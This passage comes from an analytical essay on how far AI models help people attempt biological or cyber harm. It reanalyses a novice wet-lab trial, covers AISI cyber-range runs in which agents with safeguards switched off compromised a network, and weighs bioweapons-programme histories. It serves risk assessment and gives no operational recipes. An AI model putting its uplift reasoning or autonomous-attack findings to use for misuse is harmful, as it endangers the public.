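The main evidence for the second explanation is how differently people used the models. People sent 23 prompts a day on average, but some hardly used the models over the eight weeks, and 40% never uploaded an image. A four-hour course may not have been enough to teach people to use a model effectively.

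The researchers found no significant link between success and either the amount of model use or the number of images. They could check this only for growing cells, the one core task with enough successes to analyse. The estimate for amount of use was too imprecise to rule out a real benefit, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would also hide one.

The first would mean that test scores overstate how useful the models were to novices, and the second that the trial understates what more practised novices could do with them. Hong and colleagues think both may be true. The two are related, because a vague question is more likely to get a wrong answer, and someone who doesn't know enough to ask precisely is less likely to notice the error.

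### What the notebooks showed

In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, wrote that such studies still needed a way to go through hundreds of pages of conversations and find where models gave wrong advice. Nine months later, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published an attempt to do this for the DNA task, using the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks.

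Before assembling anything by hand, participants had to choose the right materials and general method. They could do this entirely on a computer, so poor manual skill could not explain a mistake at this stage. The researchers also thought models should have been able to make these choices correctly, given enough context.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so it looked as though most had failed at the hands-on work.

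But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| People in the model group | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | Not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

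By the original count, 44 people chose correctly and then failed at the bench, but by the new count only 17 did. Another 31 had the wrong materials or the wrong method, so their last attempt would have failed even if they had carried it out perfectly.

The remaining 17 of the 65 people who failed never requested materials. So the share of failures that could be due to poor handwork after a sound plan drops from about two-thirds to about a quarter.

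This shifts much of the blame from the participants' lab technique to bad advice that they did not catch. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice in the conversations, which could ruin an attempt only if the participant acted on it. The reanalysis suggests that, at least on this task, uncaught bad advice stopped many novices before a lack of hands-on experience could. Some people had taken the trial's low uplift as proof that hands-on experience was the main barrier.

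The counts don't show how well the novices filtered the model's advice. Some of the 33 people who chose the right materials may have rejected bad advice, while others may have received good advice. Some of the 27 who chose the wrong materials may have made the mistake themselves. We would need to know what the model told each person to work out how often novices accepted right and wrong suggestions.

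The counts also don't show that models made people worse off. About 14 of the 76 people without models succeeded at the DNA task, compared with 12 of those with models, but that difference could easily be chance. The reanalysis covered only the model group, for which the original count was too high. The count may also have been too high for the internet group. If so, the finding that both groups requested the right materials about equally often is also in doubt.

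### Why 12 of 29 is not a measure of hand skill

Of the 29 people with a sound plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the share of novices who can do the handwork could be as high as that, because nobody can know whether the others would have succeeded with the right materials.

The 29 were not a random sample. People who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench, in which case the rest would have done worse than 41%.

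Counting only the last attempt could also inflate the figure. Suppose someone chose the right materials, made a manual error, decided the materials were wrong and switched to others. The reanalysis would count this person as having chosen badly, even though the manual error caused the first failure. Anyone who succeeded must have had the right materials on the last attempt.

Other problems bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Some of the 17 who failed with a sound plan may have failed because they followed bad advice about a later step, not because they lacked hands-on skill. Others may have settled on the right plan late and run out of time. With only 29 people, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from about 26% to 59%.

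As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had used the right plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That would be 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. If the people who chose the wrong plan had succeeded at only half that 41% rate when given the right one, the model group's figure would be about 24%. Correct advice might therefore have produced a clear benefit on this task or a fairly small one.

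Newer models would probably get more of these choices right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle low-quality prompts much better than the 2025 models did. Users who accept nearly everything a model tells them would gain the most from this. Novices who ask vague questions would get better answers to those questions as well as to their good ones.

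A trial with these models could well find more uplift, as the team expects. But better planning advice cannot get someone through the manual lab work, and no one has tested whether better advice about the manual work itself would. The comparison between old and new models was also based on judging their answers, without new participants, so it leaves out any change in how carefully people would check those answers.

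Forecasters who predicted 7% for a 2026 repeat did so before the reanalysis. They knew that models had not helped, but they did not know that so many attempts at one of the core tasks had depended on choices that newer models would be less likely to get wrong.

### A small pilot with expert help

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had reported a smaller experiment in December 2025. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common three-day procedure using harmless materials. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

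Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and two by the pilot's counts, although for the group without the model the figure in its text is three. This result looks much more favourable to AI than the Active Site trial, but it is very weak evidence. Even if the model made no difference, the group using it would do at least this much better on first attempts about one time in four.

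Participants also had more human help. When they got stuck, an expert gave them brief guidance, such as help writing another prompt, before a second attempt. This makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from the expert's, since an expert could also help someone who had accepted a wrong instruction.

The researchers concluded that their task was too easy to separate the groups, since people without AI could mostly complete it, at least with that help. They recommend tasks that few or no people can complete without AI, so that any benefit stands out. The risk is that such tasks may be too hard even with AI. In the Active Site trial, almost nobody in either group finished the core sequence, and the researchers learned more from the individual tasks and steps, where success rates were higher. An ideal task would be nearly impossible without a model and manageable with one, but researchers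 would need to know how much the model helps before they could choose it.

An earlier version of the pilot used a model with vision and speech. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. A novice can notice that mistake without training, but in the DNA task a wrong choice looked much like a right one. Participants also complained that o1's answers were too detailed and slowed them down, so even correct advice can take extra time to use.

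### The British institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported larger effects the same month. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

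The report doesn't give the underlying success rates, and without them an odds ratio doesn't show how many more people succeeded.

The result is close to the odds ratio of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for novices answering written questions. But it concerns a written plan, so it leaves out the laboratory work. AISI did have some model-written plans carried out in a laboratory, to check that its marking scheme could identify workable ones. This makes the marks more credible, but it doesn't show that the novices could have carried out their own plans.

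AISI also says that in its internal studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. It gives no success rates and describes no comparison group. The same claim would be true of the Active Site trial, where 69% of people with models managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of people without them.

In AISI's studies, people who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no clear sign of this. The tasks may have differed, or AISI's participants may have been better at using models. Progress could also lead to heavier use, since people who get further reach more stages at which they need advice. None of the studies assigned people to use a model more or less, so they can't show whether heavier use helps.

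When AISI tested models working alone, it found that the models of the time still struggled to design DNA constructs from start to finish. For instance, they put parts in the wrong order. This fits the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the Active Site conversations, and makes it less likely that the participants' poor questions were the whole problem.

AISI also wrote questions that imitate how a novice would ask for help, with a photograph and a description of the problem. Until mid-2025, models gave much worse advice than a doctoral student would. They then overtook experts, at about the time Active Site's participants were working. Even good answers to novice-style questions evidently did not guarantee success in the laboratory. But AISI's questions still included whatever their writers thought to mention, and many of Active Site's participants never sent a photograph.

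### Evidence since the Active Site trial

*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Researchers should be better than novices at spotting bad advice, so failure to catch the model's mistakes is unlikely to be the only reason that high test scores don't translate into success in the laboratory. However, the report did not measure uplift in a trial like Active Site's, and researchers who already know their techniques may have less to gain.

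Active Site has said it plans to repeat its trial as models improve. A repeat could use the same tasks and compare its results with the 2025 figures. Righetti considers those figures one of the trial's main contributions because experts had disagreed so widely about what novices could do without AI. If more people with models succeeded the second time, the researchers would still need to know whether the models' advice had improved or the participants had become better at judging it.

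The Los Alamos researchers suggest dividing a procedure into independent parts, so that people can attempt each part even if they failed the one before. In the DNA task, that would mean recording each person's choice of materials and then giving everyone the right ones for the hands-on work. The researchers could then measure the two abilities separately in all 77 people, instead of inferring hands-on skill from the 29 who chose the right materials.

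## When software or the result itself does the checking

A novice who chose the wrong materials in the DNA task might learn of the mistake only after the experiment failed, if at all. A faulty program, by contrast, often stops with an error message within seconds, and the model that wrote it can read the message too. The user's skill at spotting mistakes matters much less in programming tasks, because running the program catches many of them.

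### Fast and slow feedback

An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again without asking anyone. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, the agent will need five attempts on average. That takes less than a minute if each test takes ten seconds, but five weeks if each test takes a week of laboratory work, which somebody has to do. Pass@k, which gives full credit for one right answer in k tries, suits quick software tests much better than laboratory work.

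Running a program is still an imperfect check, because a faulty program can run without crashing and even pass its tests, as some did in the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort in mathematics and program search, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes included a survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% used more than a quarter of that time to check its output. The survey may have over-represented frequent AI users.

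Laboratory results can also be hard to interpret. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists possible reasons for a failed experiment besides a wrong hypothesis: problems with the procedure, materials, instrument or analysis. Similarly, if a washing machine still leaks after a repair, the instructions may have been wrong or the householder may have followed them badly.

The Active Site trial gives a rough idea of how little one failure reveals. About half of the participants who requested materials for the DNA task ended up with a sound plan, and 41% of those succeeded. Suppose a novice's plan has a 50% chance of being sound, a sound plan fails 59% of the time, and an unsound one always fails. After one failure, the chance that the plan was sound is

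$$\frac{0.5\times 0.59}{0.5\times 0.59+0.5\times 1}\approx 37\%$$

After a second failure, the probability that the plan is sound is still 26%, if the two failures are independent. If sound plans never failed, one failure would have shown that the plan was unsound.

A successful experiment can mislead people too. An agent can run a correct procedure, get a real measurement and attach an unsupported explanation to it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that nothing in the experiment catches this mistake. Someone who only wants the result may not care about the explanation, unless they rely on it for the next step.

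### The network test of December 2026

Cyber ranges, or simulated computer networks, let evaluators test an agent on a whole attack. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, in every completed run without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute had not deliberately left a way in, unlike in an earlier range. The times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

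| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that a model always succeeds. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are not conclusive either. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

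This kind of score measures performance on the whole task more directly than a mark for a written answer does. The agent had to carry out its own plan, so a wrong step wasted time and money but did not spoil the result if the agent recovered. No user had to recognise good advice, and success did not depend on how convincing a plan looked to a grader, whereas feasibility scores for written biological plans do.

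AISI's results on the earlier range show why it matters whether a score covers the whole task. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in that range's simulated attack, or 69%, but AISI reports that the model finished the whole attack in only three of ten attempts. Partial credit can likewise make a written laboratory protocol look better than it is.

The conditions of the Zero Energy test limit what its perfect score means:

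- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what a member of the public could get from them.
- The network had automated security controls but no active defenders watching for an attack and responding to it.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect began as if an attacker already had a foothold.

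The lack of defenders matters especially here, because fast feedback helps an agent only if failed attempts are cheap. AISI had noted of its earlier ranges that they imposed no penalty for setting off alerts. Let s be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt alerts someone who ends the attack. An agent that keeps trying eventually completes the step with probability

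$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)d}$$

Suppose s is 0.3. If nobody is watching, d is 0 and the agent always eventually completes the step. If d is 0.2, it completes the step 68% of the time, and five such steps in a row only 15% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the right value of d for a real company. AISI's test can't be used to estimate d because it did not measure whether the models could avoid detection.

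The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points inside and outside the network separately, which should show how much the setup error helped the models. For now, the result is better evidence about what the models can do from inside a network than about whether they can break into one.

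Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports lower scores on a second test, which covers attacks on real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level, so a perfect score on one network doesn't mean that it can attack every system. But AISI describes its own result as a minimum for what these models can do, because passing one range doesn't show their upper limit.

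### Can a model read an experiment?

A model can't rerun a biology experiment in seconds, but it might do some of the checking by reading the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) explains that researchers have to decide whether a pattern reflects biology or noise, and whether the data can support the question at all. Most novices can't do this. If a model could, a user would rely less on their own judgement to notice that something had gone wrong.

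OpenAI released a test of this ability, BioBasicsBench, on 6 November 2026. It gives agents raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, which OpenAI prepared with Ligo, an enzyme design company. The agent has to interpret the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday work. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that the BioBasicsBench tasks come from real experiments and include photographs, microscope images and instrument readings.

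GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average when allowed extra reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't mean the model's judgement is reliable in a laboratory. The model still needs to improve at interpreting images, checking controls (the comparison samples that show whether an experiment worked) and applying what it knows about the experiment.

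In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly told two patterns apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong sample. In another, it had to count bacterial colonies on a plate. It missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. A count that is 12% off may do no harm, while choosing the wrong sample could spoil all the work that follows. An average score doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common.

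BioBasicsBench is itself an output-graded test, although it grades the model's checking. Someone still has to run the experiment, include the controls and think to show the model the results. Many Active Site participants never uploaded an image, so better image reading would not have helped them.

Current models are also better at interpreting a result than at deciding what to do about it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, gave agents the records that a laboratory had at 20 real decision points and asked for the next step. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five, met 40.8% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed but had not applied it. The criteria were based on what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent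 might lose points for a different but equally good choice.

### When real equipment gives the feedback

In AI Scientists' Last Exam, a test by researchers from 13 laboratories, seven models proposed harmless experiments, such as mixing liquids to match a target colour. Automated equipment carried them out and returned the measurements. The researchers collected 4,079 real experiments, according to DeepTech深科技. Most tasks allowed only 12 rounds, and in the hardest mixing task none of the 54 runs met the strict target.

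Models generally did better in simulation than in real experiments. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimising simulated experiments and 16.46 for real ones. Real equipment adds measurement noise and mechanical errors, and a model that treats the readings as accurate may correct for a problem that isn't there.

The researchers also introduced hidden errors in how the equipment dispensed liquid. The models got back to the target in 12 of 20 such runs. Gemini had been the best at optimising experiments, but failed all three times. Claude retested an old mixture and correctly concluded that something had changed, but kept combining measurements from before and after the change until the final round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency, but attributed it to noise and never recovered.

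Simulated laboratories may therefore overstate the abilities of the models they test, and some simulations are inaccurate in other ways. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a language model simulated a laboratory, and its replies differed from the real records on 41% of requests when it had only the task description and on 14% when it had the raw materials. Sequitur Research also tested GPT-6.2 in simulation, and according to Turner, the test included asking the model to design a way to validate its own initial findings. This simulation may be more accurate, but the result would still need to be confirmed on real equipment.

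### Shared blind spots

A model can also check its own or another model's advice before anyone acts on it. This adds little if the checker makes the same mistakes. Sampling the same model repeatedly has this problem because, as Tan and colleagues found, models give some of the same wrong answers every time. A second model may catch more mistakes, depending on how similar its errors are to the first model's.

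*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this similarity on a set of hard science questions. It counts how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them was wrong. The figure ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs of models.

Suppose two models both answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. At the lowest rate of shared wrong answers, they would give the same wrong answer to about one of the other 40, so 60 of the 61 answers they agreed on would be right. At the highest rate, they would share about 19 wrong answers, so only 60 of 79 would be right, and a user who took agreement as proof would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

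Errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). So as models improve, they make fewer errors, but checking with a second model may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three older models on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the models' errors were equally large, averaging all three forecasts would reduce the typical error by about 8%, whereas averaging forecasts from three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 32%.

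Shared errors can distort the scores themselves, because many tests use AI models as graders. Reflection AI uses a majority vote of three models, which protects against a mistake made by only one grader. But if all three graders make the same mistake as the model under test, a wrong answer gets full marks. Expert-written rubrics reduce this risk by specifying what the graders should look for.

A program that crashes or a machine that leaks provides evidence that doesn't depend on any model's assessment. The model can still misinterpret that evidence, as Claude and Kimi did.

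### Which scores depend most on the user

Scores for advice on laboratory work, including VCT scores and marks for written protocols, depend heavily on the user. Errors in the advice may surface late or look like poor handwork, and until they are identified, only the user's judgement can keep a wrong answer from wasting an attempt. BioBasicsBench scores depend somewhat less on the user because the model does some of the judging, but someone still has to supply the evidence and act on the answer.

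The Zero Energy score depends very little on the user's ability to filter the model's output. A user would need a goal and access to the model without its safeguards, but would not have to tell the model's good ideas from its bad ones. For someone who could do none of the work alone, the agent's success rate in such a test is close to the uplift the model would give them under the same conditions.

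Some biology experiments give feedback that a machine can measure, while some computing tests, such as a written quiz about cyberattacks, still leave the user to judge the answers. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The laboratory's measurements, rather than a user's opinion, showed which mixtures worked. DeepTech深科技 reports that after six rounds the cost of production was about 40% below the previous best. Such cases are still uncommon. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are mostly in chemistry, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

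## What different threat actors could check for themselves

When no machine checks the model's answers, what a score means depends on who reads them. Security analysts call anyone who might attempt serious harm a threat actor. A lone novice, a person with some relevant training, a team with experts and a state programme would probably differ greatly in how well they could recognise bad advice. No published study has measured how often any of them accepts right advice (a in the washing machine example) or wrong advice (b). The evidence comes from trials with law-abiding volunteers and from histories of weapons programmes that predate language models.

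### From manual skill to expert judgement

People who disagree about how much novices could do with a model's help often disagree about tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues, who are scientists at SecureBio, think the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. In October 2026 they published a scale that runs from routine execution to expert judgement. The learning times are their own estimates, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The last column below adds a harmless equivalent.

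| Skill | Time to learn | In a washing machine repair |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Refitting a hose |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Working through the manual without missing a step |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Seeing that a leak comes from a worn seal |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Using the instructions on a different machine |
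| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years | Finding a fault that isn't in any manual |
| Expert judgement | Often years, with mentors | Doubting an instruction before trying it |

Filtering depends mostly on the lower half of the table. Someone who can recognise common failures may see that a repair has gone wrong, but only after following the bad instruction. Rejecting the instruction beforehand usually takes more knowledge. If the scale is about right, a motivated beginner could learn within months to carry out procedures but remain a poor judge of advice for years.

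Jia and colleagues conclude that a lack of basic laboratory skill is a weak barrier to misuse and that biosecurity professionals risk relying on it too much. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that some 7,500 students enter an international competition in biological engineering each year. They add that training materials are easy to find and many procedures tolerate some error, but they accept that a lack of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices.

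The figures for degrees and competitions show that many people can learn these skills with teachers, equipment and colleagues. They are weaker evidence about a person working alone. The Active Site trial came closer to that situation. Many novices in it learned to grow cells without AI, but very few people finished the whole sequence.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, gives a much more demanding account of what people need to know. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the American and Soviet programmes with the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. According to a review by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, the book argues that access to materials and documents did not decide how far these programmes got, because much of the necessary knowledge was unwritten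 and specific to particular people and places. Some of it passed between people only when they worked together for a long time, and some was spread across a team so that no single member knew all of it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has since applied the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She writes that users who lack knowledge of the field cannot judge whether a model's guidance is accurate. Experts can interpret it better but would still have to validate it in the laboratory. Even guidance without errors would be hard for a novice to use, because a novice would still lack manual skill and the experience needed to adapt the guidance to local conditions.

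Both sides think that judgement takes years to acquire and that novices lack it. They disagree mainly over how much judgement a harmful outcome requires. Jia and colleagues, writing about laboratory procedures, hold that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is writing about whole weapons programmes, in which each stage calls for different expertise and a failure at any stage can end the effort. Someone could accept SecureBio's learning times and still think she is right about whole programmes. Public experiments cannot settle the disagreement because they use harmless stand-ins for part of the work.

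Models might also supply the judgement. Harvard's Belfer Center argues in a report on AI and biotechnology that language models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that a model's reply is one more written instruction, and the user still has to decide whether to believe it. Her account fits the DNA task well, since the 2025 models gave Active Site's participants bad advice on it. But a user who receives correct advice has less need to judge it, so her objection weakens as models make fewer mistakes. Her points about manual skill and teamwork do not depend on the model's accuracy.

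### The lone novice and the partly trained

Researchers know most about novices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of Active Site's participants went ahead with the wrong materials in the DNA task, and novices in the written trial by Zhang and colleagues were often wrong when they felt certain. Both results suggest that people new to a field are poor at recognising bad advice in it. We can only infer how much better the same people would be after a year of practice, and SecureBio's scale is an informed guess about it.

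There is less evidence about people with some relevant training, and it is harder to interpret. The scores in Anthropic's protocol trial don't show how many of the remaining errors the PhD biologists had noticed. Experience helped the radiologists who received false suggestions, but that experiment tested them in their own speciality, which is the most favourable case.

A qualification can also be in the wrong subject. Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s before its nerve agent attacks, put a trained virologist, Seiichi Endo, in charge of its biological work. Much of that work involved bacteria, which Endo did not know well, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on a study that drew on interviews with former members. Sorting threat actors by degree would have classed Endo as an expert, although his ability to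 judge advice on work with bacteria might have been much closer to a novice's. It is unknown how close a person's training must be to the task before it improves filtering, and the trials with PhD biologists have been too small to show this.

The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, are the usual example of an attack by someone with real expertise. The Justice Department (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases, planned and carried out the attacks alone. If so, the attacker was a lone expert, a kind of actor that is easy to overlook on a scale that runs from lone novices to teams and states.

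The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Ivins died in 2008, before any trial. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) says that a committee reviewing the scientific side of the investigation found that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee offered no finding on anyone's guilt. It also tried to draw conclusions about the sender from the material, but Arab News quotes its report as reaching "no significant conclusions regarding the skill set of the perpetrator". The letters are a reason to take trained individuals seriously, but we can't learn from them how well such people check their work, because the findings don't show whether the sender made mistakes and noticed them.

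### Teams and states

A team has more people who might notice a mistake. The only recent trial evidence comes from the crop protection exercise. Specialist knowledge added little there, but the five teams were working openly on a defensive problem.

Aum Shinrikyo shows how a group can lose the benefit of having several people look at the same work. Its senior members helped run the weapons programmes day to day, so they were close enough to see problems. But CNAS reports that they often exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. The group kept returning to biological weapons despite a series of errors. Its members must have known that some attempts had failed, since they tried again, but it is much less clear that they understood why.

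Asahara seems to have noticed that something was wrong. Eden and colleagues mention his speculation that American statements about how easy such weapons were to make had been planted to mislead terrorist groups. Coming to distrust a source after it has led nowhere is a kind of filtering, but his suspicion came late and did not reveal which of the group's own steps were mistaken.

States can employ many experts and give them years to work, but the Soviet history suggests that this was not enough for one site to check and use another's instructions. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a Russian institute sent two weapons it had designed to other facilities for production, with extensive written protocols. The staff there could not produce them until the original designers came to help in person. In one case, production took five years. The staff were trained and had good reason to trust the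 source, but the protocols left out things that their writers knew.

Fear and secrecy can also stop experts from reporting what they see. According to Eden and colleagues' account of the book, central planning, political interference and secrecy led people in the Soviet programme to focus on following correct procedures and sometimes to fake results. The Iraqi and South African programmes chose participants for loyalty over technical credentials. Iraq started with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime soon replaced many professional scientists with party loyalists.

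Jacques Hymans, a political scientist and one of the reviewers, largely agrees with the book but finds gaps in its argument. It is hard to explain how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if it was so badly organised. Hymans suggests that its sheer size may have sheltered scientists from Moscow, whereas those in the smaller Iraqi programme could not escape Saddam Hussein. The book also never defines success. It counts the South African programme as a failure, although that programme carried out the narrower task it was given. Without a definition, readers cannot tell whether the barriers would stop an actor with modest aims or only one that wanted a dependable military weapon.

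None of these programmes used a language model, so we can only infer how a state's scientists would handle one. They could probably test a model's suggestions themselves, and if so, its errors would mostly slow them down. But the histories give reasons to doubt that they would admit to their superiors that a suggestion had failed.

### Who gains first

Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that novices were the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can tell good output from bad, so they should benefit from a model well before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices succeed, people with more knowledge may have been getting useful help for years. The critics are most concerned about people who have some expertise but lack a particular piece of knowledge. They also note that Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees.

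The five-step washing machine repair gives an idea of how large the head start could be. To have an even chance of finishing, each user needs a model that is right at least this often on each step:

| User | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| Strong checker | 43% |
| Weak checker | 82% |
| Accepts everything | 87% |

The strong checker can therefore make good use of a model that would be nearly useless to the other two. These figures rest on the same assumptions as before and leave out what the users could do without a model. How long the head start lasted would depend on how quickly models improved from 43% to 87%, and progress has been fast lately.

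One reply is that novices are far more numerous. If N is the number of people in a group, r the share of them who would attempt serious harm, and q the chance that an attempt succeeds, then

$$\text{successes added by a model} = N \times r \times (q_{\text{with}}-q_{\text{without}})$$

In a rough version of this argument, if one person in a million would make the attempt, that is about 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. A rise of 0.01 percentage points in the novices' chance of success, which is too small for any trial to detect, would then add as much risk as a rise of 15 points in the experts' chance.

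The weak point in this calculation is r, because nobody knows its value and it may differ between the two groups. The calculation also counts all successes equally, though an expert's might do more harm. If novices have no realistic chance of success even with a model, the difference in brackets is zero for them, so it doesn't matter how many there are.

Another reply is that experts need less help. Someone who would succeed nine times in ten without a model can gain at most ten percentage points. This argument is strongest against studying leading specialists. It is weaker against studying partly trained people with a specific gap, whose chance of success without help may be close to a novice's.

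Experts also lose some of their advantage as models become very accurate, as the strong checker did in the five-step repair. On this view, experts still gain first, but novices may follow quite soon after, at least on short tasks where the hard part is knowing what to do.

There is little direct evidence on whether novices or partly trained people would become a concern first. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, people with PhDs appeared to gain more than students, while Anthropic's red-teamers had the opposite impression, but neither is strong evidence. I think there is a strong case for adding trials with partly trained people while keeping those with novices, because the two groups could become a concern at different times and a result for one may not apply to the other.

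Trials are harder to run with experts than with novices. Novices with almost no experience are fairly interchangeable, but an expert three years into a research career would perform very differently from one with twenty years of practice. The critics suggest comparing each expert with themselves on two matched tasks, one with a model and one without, with half of the participants using the model first. This removes most of the effect of differences between people, but it works only if the tasks are equally hard and people don't carry over what they learned from one to the other. With about a hundred experts, ordinary random assignment might be enough. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends the simpler approach of observing scientists who already use AI in their experiments and recording what goes wrong and how they deal with it.

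### How volunteers differ from real actors

Volunteers in a trial have less reason to persist than someone intent on causing harm, and few would persist as Aum Shinrikyo did. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy Secretary who led the study of the group, found it striking that it "kept coming back" to biological weapons, CNAS reports.

Real actors may also have more time than the eight weeks of the Active Site trial. Eight weeks is, by SecureBio's estimates, long enough to learn manual techniques and perhaps to start recognising common failures, but far too short to learn to diagnose new ones. A trial of that length mostly measures how well beginners judge advice, even if they would not have stayed beginners for long.

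Selection could bias the results in either direction. Researchers recruit people who meet set criteria and are willing to follow rules. A covert organisation may pick people for their loyalty, and nobody selects a person acting alone. We know very little about how such people would compare with students as judges of technical advice. We can't learn this from the histories, because they cover only a handful of programmes, most of which were exposed or abandoned.

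Secrecy mostly makes learning harder. Active Site's participants could work openly in a real laboratory, while a covert group has to hide what it is doing as it learns. The researchers blocked e-mail and posting on forums, so participants could not ask other people for advice, and in that one respect they may have been more isolated than some real actors. Japanese police were slow to pursue Aum Shinrikyo, but even occasional police activity led the group to shelve its weapons programmes several times. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that most covert programmes begin with little relevant expertise, and that the way they organise themselves to avoid detection then hinders learning.

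Secrecy and fear also affect what people do after they notice an error. Active Site's participants could record a failed attempt in their notebooks and try again the next day without consequences for themselves, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's leaders had a reason to describe a similar failure to Asahara as progress.

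## How developers use the scores in safety decisions

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before they know who will use it. Anthropic's capability thresholds for biological weapons describe both the people a model would help and the help it would give them. Most automated tests don't involve those people, so the company has to judge what a score implies about how much the model would help them. Its reports on four models from 2026 show how it has made that judgment.

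### The users in the thresholds

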